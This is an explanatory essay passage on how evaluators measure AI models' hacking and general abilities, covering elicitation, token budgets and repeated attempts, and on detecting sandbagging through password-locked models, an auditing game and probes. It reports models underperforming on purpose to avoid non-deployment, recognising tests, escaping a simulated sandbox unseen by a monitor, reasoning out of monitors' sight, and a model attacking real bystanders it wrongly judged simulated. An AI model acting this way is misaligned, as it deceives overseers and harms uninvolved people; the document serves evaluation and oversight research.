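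The dispute over cost is harder to resolve because it depends on the choice of competitor. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of the seven tests that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. This shows that an American company sold a model about as good at a similar price. AISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar results on the short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 at $0.28. A defender worried about how many attacks a rival can afford would learn more from AISI's comparison if the rival would otherwise have used Opus 4.5, and more from CAISI's if it would have used the cheapest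 adequate model.

### Kimi K3 and hacking

A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

The institutes used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for milestones, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The Last Ones is a longer exercise with 32 steps and about 20 connected computers. AISI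 estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench averages. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparing the models.

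UK AISI and CAISI list several ways the exercise is easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end. The model also starts with access to the network. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

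The comparison also depends on the institutes having tested the American models with system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. This is the right comparison for a defender who wants to know which developer has the more capable model. But a criminal would face the safeguards on the public American models, so they might still get more help from Kimi K3.

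The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's position on their overall hacking scale is less certain than the other models'. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they estimated its position from ExploitBench alone. A model that was unusually bad at attacking browsers but good at other kinds of hacking would get too low a score.

The results for GLM-5.2 show how much the test set-up can matter. CAISI's own report earlier in July gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gave it 24.4%. The difference is more than three times the standard error, so it probably reflects a change in how the evaluators ran the test, such as a different harness or token budget. The standard error doesn't cover changes of that kind.

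### When one number hides an uneven profile

Kimi K3 looks much closer to the frontier on general tests than on hacking. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested hacking, and scaling01 counted 30 wins over Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 over Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked the model third on its general index. On that index, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it more as a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why the model is weaker at hacking.

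An uneven profile can even reverse the ranking of two models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Its results beside those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 46.9% | 40.0% |
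| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.7% | 84.3% |

Kimi K2 Thinking and Opus 4 scored within a point of each other on two tests of general knowledge. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on Epoch AI's index, at 146.1 against 143.0. A defender who used the index to judge which model posed the greater hacking threat would have chosen the wrong one, because Opus 4 did better on both hacking tests and on the software test.

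The one-parameter model can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that the stronger of two models has the advantage on every task. DeepSeek V4's results also violate this assumption. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points higher, which should give it about three times the odds of success on any task. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on OTIS-AIME, so Opus 4.6 should have scored about 99%, but it scored 92%. The assumption also affects DeepSeek V4's published score of 32% on CTF-Archive. CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to fill in the rest, so the score would be off if the missing puzzles were unusually hard or easy for this particular model.

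Multidimensional versions of the theory give each model several abilities instead of one. Ai2, an American research institute, used such a version to study what benchmarks measure. One benchmark, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer, and counts wrong answers and refusals as safe. Ai2 found that WMDP scores depended more on general reasoning than on safety, and that models with stronger reasoning looked less safe. A defender relying on WMDP might therefore mistake a weak model for one with effective safeguards.

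Such a model needs more data because it estimates more abilities, and a defender facing a new system may not have enough. A simpler option is to fit a separate one-parameter scale for each field that matters. CAISI does this for hacking, and the result can differ from the overall estimate. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, but CAISI found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

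## How the tester's own effort limits the result

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in a simple harness and limited each task to a million tokens by its own weighted count. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because those evaluators use different prompts, harnesses and budgets.

A test score therefore describes a model together with one tester's set-up. Let $s(e)$ be the model's success rate in set-up $e$, $T$ the set-ups that the tester tried, and $O$ those that an opponent could use. Then, apart from sampling error,

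$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in O} s(e) \quad \text{if } T \subseteq O$$

The tester's best score is a lower bound on what the opponent can get from the same model if the opponent can do everything the tester did, which is not always the case. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with the models' hacking safeguards disabled. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs. The bound holds for an opponent who built the model or has its weights, but not necessarily for an ordinary customer, who faces the safeguards.

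### An early estimate and what changed

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much it matters in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well after enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

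For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use improved the small model's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques in the survey improved results by more than a 5-fold increase would have, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

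Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers, and a technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with hacking. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran its own experiment on 195 agent tasks. In the same basic harness, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

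The developer had captured most of the measured gain before any outsider worked on the model. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version, which probably exaggerates the developer's share. Harnesses have also become much more complex since then, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out in a follow-up to the 2023 survey. The biggest change since 2023, though, is that agents can now make use of far more computing on a single task. That gain depends on how much the tester spends, so a single multiplier can't describe it.

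### Prompts, tools and harnesses

METR (2026) found that developers' own coding agents did not clearly get more out of their models than METR's general-purpose harnesses did. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the agent completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer time horizon than METR's harness in 14.5%.

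One possible reason is that companies build Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks had no such person. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. An attacker who supervises the agent might therefore get more out of either product than this comparison shows.

A poor harness can lower a score. In the 2024 experiment, the same model did noticeably worse with two popular open-source harnesses than with METR's most basic one.

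Adapting the prompt to the task can help much more than swapping one general harness for another. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an open-weight Qwen model 36 hacking puzzles from a contest for high school students. It solved 58% on a single try. They then had the model read the record of each failed attempt, rewrite its own instructions and try again. This raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, for less than $36 of computing.

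Some of that gain came from trying more than once, since the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt worked. But rewriting the prompt also worked better than repeating the same one. In another experiment, the same model redesigned its own harness using 54 practice puzzles. The best redesign raised its first-attempt success rate, although many of the intermediate versions were worse.

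### Larger token budgets

On hacking tasks, agents gain a great deal from being able to work for longer. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular ran models on private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget $B$:

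$$s(B) \approx s(B_0) + g\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

Each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, $g$. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single run with the 50-million limit costs only about $10 on average, but a tester needs many tasks and several runs of each.

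A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the length of hacking task the leading models complete 80% of the time is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May 2026, when the longest in its suite took a person 12 hours.

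AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this need for more tokens on longer tasks from the case where extra tokens make an agent more likely to succeed at the same task. Failing a short puzzle at every budget is therefore better evidence of a missing skill than running out of tokens on a large program.

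The most thorough comparison comes from AISI's researchers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models much larger budgets on seven benchmarks. These are the average gains on the five that they ran under identical conditions:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
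| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Token budgets matter on the two software tests, even though the gains there were small. Those gains were measured from the top of the usual range, and AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. Similarly, METR's Claude Code runs began with 8 million tokens, and a fourfold increase barely changed the result. On AISI's short hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

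McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A budget that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for its successor.

### Twenty tries at 5%

An opponent can also run the same agent again and again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

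$$1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time would then succeed at least once in 20 tries about 64% of the time.

Real tries aren't independent. A benchmark average of 5% may combine tasks that the model always solves with tasks that it never will, and repetition helps only with those in between:

| Success rates behind the 5% average | Tasks solved within 20 tries |
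|---|---|
| Every task at 5% | 64% |
| Half the tasks at 10%, half at zero | 44% |
| One task in 20 always solved, the rest never | 5% |

For a given average, plain repetition can't do better than the first row. To find out how much it really helps, a tester has to run each task several times. From $n$ runs of a task with $c$ successes, the usual estimate of the chance of solving it within $k$ tries is

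$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One success in 12 runs gives 5/12, or about 42%, for five tries.

Measured curves usually keep rising, but more slowly than the independent formula predicts. Wei and colleagues cite a common fit of the form $e^{-ak^{-b}}$, with $a$ and $b$ positive. With the illustrative values $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, the curve starts at 5% on one try and reaches 30% after 20 tries and 64% after nearly 600. The rise can continue over a very large number of tries. METR (2026), a review of ways to report agents' ability, quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from close to zero on one try to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million.

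More tries help only if someone can identify the one that worked. METR also cites an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which choosing an answer by majority vote, or by another model's scores, stopped improving after several hundred tries. In hacking, the attacker usually knows at once whether a try worked, because a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. An opponent working on an open scientific question has no such check. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose by 25 points if the software told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 if it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct.

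Live targets also react to attacks. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and an administrator may notice the attempt. For such targets, Wei and colleagues count only the first try. They contrast these targets with work that an attacker can restart at will, such as looking for flaws in a downloaded program. An attacker that doesn't need to rob a particular company can also make a fresh attempt on each new victim.

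Whether a fixed computing budget is better spent on one long attempt or several short ones can depend on the benchmark and the model. Splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on TerminalBench from 66% to 72%. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who tries only one approach may miss part of what the model can do.

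### What fine-tuning adds, and who can do it

A defender with query access can try all of these methods, as far as prices, rate limits and account bans allow. Some providers also sell a limited form of fine-tuning through an API. METR's 2024 experiment used OpenAI's service, which accepted only examples for the model to imitate and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR thought full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

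With the weights, a tester can train the model on its own successes. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs from the practice puzzles and trained the Qwen model on them. After five passes through this small set, the model did better on the separate test puzzles than before, however many tries it had. After ten passes, it did better on a single try at the practice puzzles but worse when it had many tries, because its attempts had become too similar. The method needs no expert and no stronger model, only a way to recognise success. (Fine-tuning can also uncover abilities that a model is deliberately hiding.)

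An opponent may have better training material than the tester. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a victim's systems, builds a copy and lets the agent practise on it before any live attempt. An outside evaluator can't measure how much this practice would help without a similar copy. A company testing a model against its own network is better placed, because it knows the network at least as well as any attacker. Opponents can also add tools for one kind of target, or use reinforcement learning instead of simple imitation, which Wei and colleagues left untested.

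Some opponents won't put this much effort into elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests using different levels of elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. A score from a public harness and a small budget may describe what a lone criminal could achieve fairly well, but estimating what a state agency could achieve requires the most expensive methods the tester can afford. The low-budget score also goes out of date, because falling token prices let the criminal afford next year what only the agency can afford now.

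### When to stop testing

The practical rule is to stop when performance has levelled off over both budgets and methods. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of tries and the length of each run until the score stops improving, and publishing the evidence that it has. McFadyen and colleagues define levelling off by the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

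Here $y$ is the score in percentage points and the cap is the largest budget tested. They treat a curve as flat if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below one point per tenfold increase in budget. This is a demanding standard for a small test. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two give 1.3, which no longer counts as flat. A tester should therefore look at both the slope and which tasks the model solved late.

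A tester has to read the model's failures to judge whether other methods might help. METR's (2024) guidelines separate spurious failures, such as refusals, formatting errors and bugs in the harness, from mistakes that have no obvious fix. The tester should remove all the spurious failures and then work on the main causes of the rest, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. At the end, the tester declares that another team probably couldn't do much better, and ideally another team then tries. METR calls these recommendations reasoned guesses. They also allow a tester to stop after fixing the five main causes if new ones keep appearing, even though the model's score could still improve.

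Irregular proposes a cheaper guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls and then rises as the budget grows, so a tester could choose the budget where it is lowest. But that budget may not show the most ability. Suppose a short attempt costs $0.50 and works 5% of the time, while a long one costs $10 and works 30% of the time. The cost per success is $10 for the short attempts and $33 for the long ones, but some tasks may be solvable only in a long attempt. Similarly, Optstop, a tool from AISI that stops a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough, can show that a success rate is well measured at one budget, but the rate may still rise at a larger one.

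Even a score that stops rising with more tokens doesn't establish a ceiling on what a model can do. HealthBench scores hardly moved when a single run got more tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total among ten separate runs, and counted an answer as a pass if it beat the median score, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. joelbkr explains in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR's researchers saw a similar pattern on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, where single runs levelled off but the best result from many runs kept improving. An agent on those tasks can see its own score, so a simple harness could run the attempts one after another and keep the best.

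The agent may also stop too early. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small model, joelbkr reports that several stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Or the test may be too easy. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of both the oldest and the newest model levelled off, probably because the oldest was stuck and the newest had little left to gain.

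Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer: taking precautions before a model's measured ability reaches the level considered dangerous. The evidence doesn't support a standard size for this buffer, because the effect of extra testing effort varies. METR found no clear improvement from switching to the developers' own harnesses, but the time horizon AISI measured on hacking tasks grew about sevenfold when the token budget increased twentyfold. A defender who has tested a model on hacking with only 2.5 million tokens therefore needs a much larger buffer than one who has tried 50 million tokens, several harnesses and repeated attempts.

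## Checking whether a model is withholding ability

Larger budgets and better prompts bring out a model's best performance only if the model isn't withholding ability. A model may score misleadingly low because it refuses the task, because its developer built it to do badly on tests, or because it has its own strategic reasons to do badly, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would bring. Refusals are usually visible in the answers, but a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) can look exactly like a weak one, whether the developer or the model planned it.

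### Separating refusal from inability

Even visible refusals can distort a result if the tester counts them as failures. In late 2026 AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, without alerting a monitor that checked their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts on the weakest sandbox, while earlier models stayed below 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, which AISI excluded from the calculation.

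If AISI had counted the refusals as failures, the success rate would have been

$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$$

which looks almost the same as the earlier models' results. The 45% figure has its own weakness, because it assumes that the model would have done equally well in the runs it refused. If it would have failed all of them, its true success rate is 16%, and if it would have succeeded in all of them, the rate is 80%. A defender can narrow that range only by getting the model to try, either with a version that doesn't refuse or, for an open model, by removing the refusals.

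A model can underperform even though nobody planned it. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that if developers train a model only to stop refusing openly, it may learn to give poor answers instead. They also warn that shallow attempts to delete dangerous knowledge can hide the ability without removing it.

### Underperforming on purpose

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer that hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. The developer may only need to instruct the model to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models what score to aim for on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Models that reasoned better and followed instructions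 better were more prone to underperform when told to. A defender who reaches a model through an API can't see what instructions its operator has added.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the best-known example of a model underperforming for its own reasons. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

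The researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat. The law firm CMS summarised AISI's findings in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026). According to the summary, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but AISI had not yet found evidence of any trying to do so spontaneously. Much more capable models have appeared since then.

### Scores below chance

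A defender who sees only a model's answers might borrow a method that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-choice questions should still guess about 25 correctly, and will get 14 or fewer in only about one in 200 tests. A score well below 25 suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested whether small language models told to underperform would score below chance, and they did not. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction by mostly choosing answers in a particular position. On four-option questions with evenly spread correct answers, a model that always answers B will get about a quarter right, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses.

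A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options to expose this habit. It warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both a weaker model's score and its spread of answers, in which case neither check would work.

### Password-locked models

To find out which methods recover hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. They usually train a password-locked model, which performs well when a secret string of text is in the prompt and otherwise imitates a weaker model. The researchers use the password to measure its real ability, then try to bring out that ability without the password. If $s$ is the score in each condition, the share they recover is

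$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

A model that scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after the researchers' efforts has $R = 30/40$, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, MMLU and finding mistakes in code, mostly by training them to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On tasks that call for long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only one letter and gives the model little information.

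Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on programming examples restored performance in mathematics, in some cases even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject outside the locked material did little.

Poor examples were a more serious limit. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but remained well short of their real ability. Adding more examples didn't help. A defender who suspects that a model is better at something than any available expert or model will have only examples of this kind.

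Sometimes a defender can't write a good answer but can recognise one, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. At a success rate of one in 50, the locked model produces about 13 correct answers per round to learn from, but at one in 10,000, most rounds produce none. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a solution.

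None of this shows whether a clever prompt would have worked, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist prompting. Hofstätter and colleagues used a tougher lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still recover the hidden ability, but steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) failed against the tougher lock.

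### The auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but a defender usually doesn't, and may also suspect models that are simply weak. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, studied this harder problem by running a contest. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them password-locked sandbaggers and the rest honest. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which they were holding back. To win, the blue team had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every honest model.

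The teams first played a practice round with simple models. The blue team had 40 person-hours and could only read transcripts and try prompts. It caught one of the two sandbaggers because some of that model's errors looked deliberate, and it became moderately suspicious of the other. It accused none of the three honest models.

For the final game the red team made the problem harder. It trained its sandbaggers on the real output of a weaker model, so that their mistakes would look natural, and gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

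| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on a broad range of tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only, with a habit of using double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with the same habit | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

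The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have got three right. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the more thorough of the two sandbaggers. The correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak wasn't, than on the hacking puzzles. The researchers suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence to meet the 90% threshold.

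The game involved five models and one blue team, so it can't give a reliable error rate. It does show that a competent team with plenty of time can be badly wrong about whether a model is withholding ability.

### Why the black-box evidence misled

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but plenty in those of the honest models. When Baobab, one of the honest models, scored 49.9% on a science test, an AI agent helping to read the transcripts suggested that the model had aimed for half marks to avoid attention.

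Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the same model the blue team used as its trusted example of honest behaviour. The red team had added layers that did nothing, which raised the parameter count. The blue team expected a model of that size to do better and took Yew's errors, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging. A defender who expects too much of a model because of its size could make the same mistake.

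The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. A defender with only query access would have had few other methods available. The team ran the tests with many different prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model's score to jump if a prompt happened to disrupt the sandbagging. But honest models' scores jumped too, and different models responded to different prompts. Yew gained more than Cedar.

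### What the weights added

The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It trained them by telling a model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how that activity differed. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, though no black-box method had shown that Cedar was deceptive.

The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results. The probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had planned, and nobody found a clean way to subtract that effect. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, but the team discovered this in time because Oak's deception scores didn't rise when it was told to underperform.

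After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which might disrupt the withholding more than the ability. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, its best score under noise averaged 1.09 times its normal score, compared with 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. This gap is too small and irregular to identify a sandbagger. In models that had only been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2, so success on simple cases was again a poor guide to harder ones.

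Training worked much better. The blue team trained the target repeatedly on one correct solution written by a Claude model. Cedar's scores rose above those it achieved with its password. Training on one science solution also raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 percentage points. Oak was hiding only its skill at the puzzles, so training it on examples of other tasks didn't improve its puzzle score. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a puzzle. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

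But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so $R$ is about 2.7. Most of the 35 points must therefore be improvement unrelated to sandbagging. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

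Training is thus better at recovering ability than at proving that a model was hiding it. A defender who wants to know what the target model can do may not need that proof. If one example raises the score by 35 points, the higher score is the better estimate whether the model was sandbagging or just badly prompted, unless the model has memorised the answer, as in tic-tac-toe. To train the model, the defender needs its weights or a fine-tuning service, and a correct example of each skill that matters. Training models to stop refusing had unlocked hidden ability in some earlier studies, but in this one it didn't raise any model's scores and lowered many of them.

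### Planted sandbaggers and natural ones

These results carry over to real systems only if password-locked models resemble the models that defenders will meet. They are a reasonable stand-in for the models of a developer who sets out to fool evaluators, since that developer could train a model in much the same way. But a real developer might also try to make fine-tuning fail, which Greenblatt and colleagues didn't model, or train the model against probes, which the rules of the auditing game didn't allow the red team to do. Success rates against a developer who does either could be lower.

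The comparison with password-locked models is weaker for a model that sandbags by its own strategy. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, often trained into it in a short final stage. When Greenblatt and colleagues built small toy models with the lock present from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. A model that sandbags strategically might also resist the training, either by performing well only where it suspects it is being trained or by failing so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

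A natural sandbagger might be easier to catch in other ways, because it has to work out when and how to underperform, and may write that reasoning down. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models on programming tasks sometimes wrote that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. A tester would have had to check both their reasoning and their scores to learn that they had intended to underperform but didn't.

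This advantage may be shrinking. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can reason this much without writing it down may also be able to plan a low score that way. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

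### Recognising a test is not failing it

A model can't deliberately underperform only on tests unless it can tell when it is being tested, and models are getting good at that. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, these models' rate of recognising the test rose from near zero to close to that of American models, with Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 80%.

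Both results come from tests of conduct, in which a model that spots the test might behave better than usual. They don't show that it would do worse on a test of skill. Nor does recognition say much about whether a particular model is sandbagging, because honest models recognise tests too. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest model does so in 96% of runs and a sandbagger in all of them. By Bayes' rule, seeing a model recognise the test multiplies the odds that it is a sandbagger by

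$$\frac{P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{sandbagger})}{P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{1}{0.96} \approx 1.04$$

If the odds were 1 to 9 before, a 10% chance, the chance afterwards is about 10.4%.

Models that think they are in a test don't always hold back. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. That belief could have made the model show more of its hacking ability than it otherwise would have.

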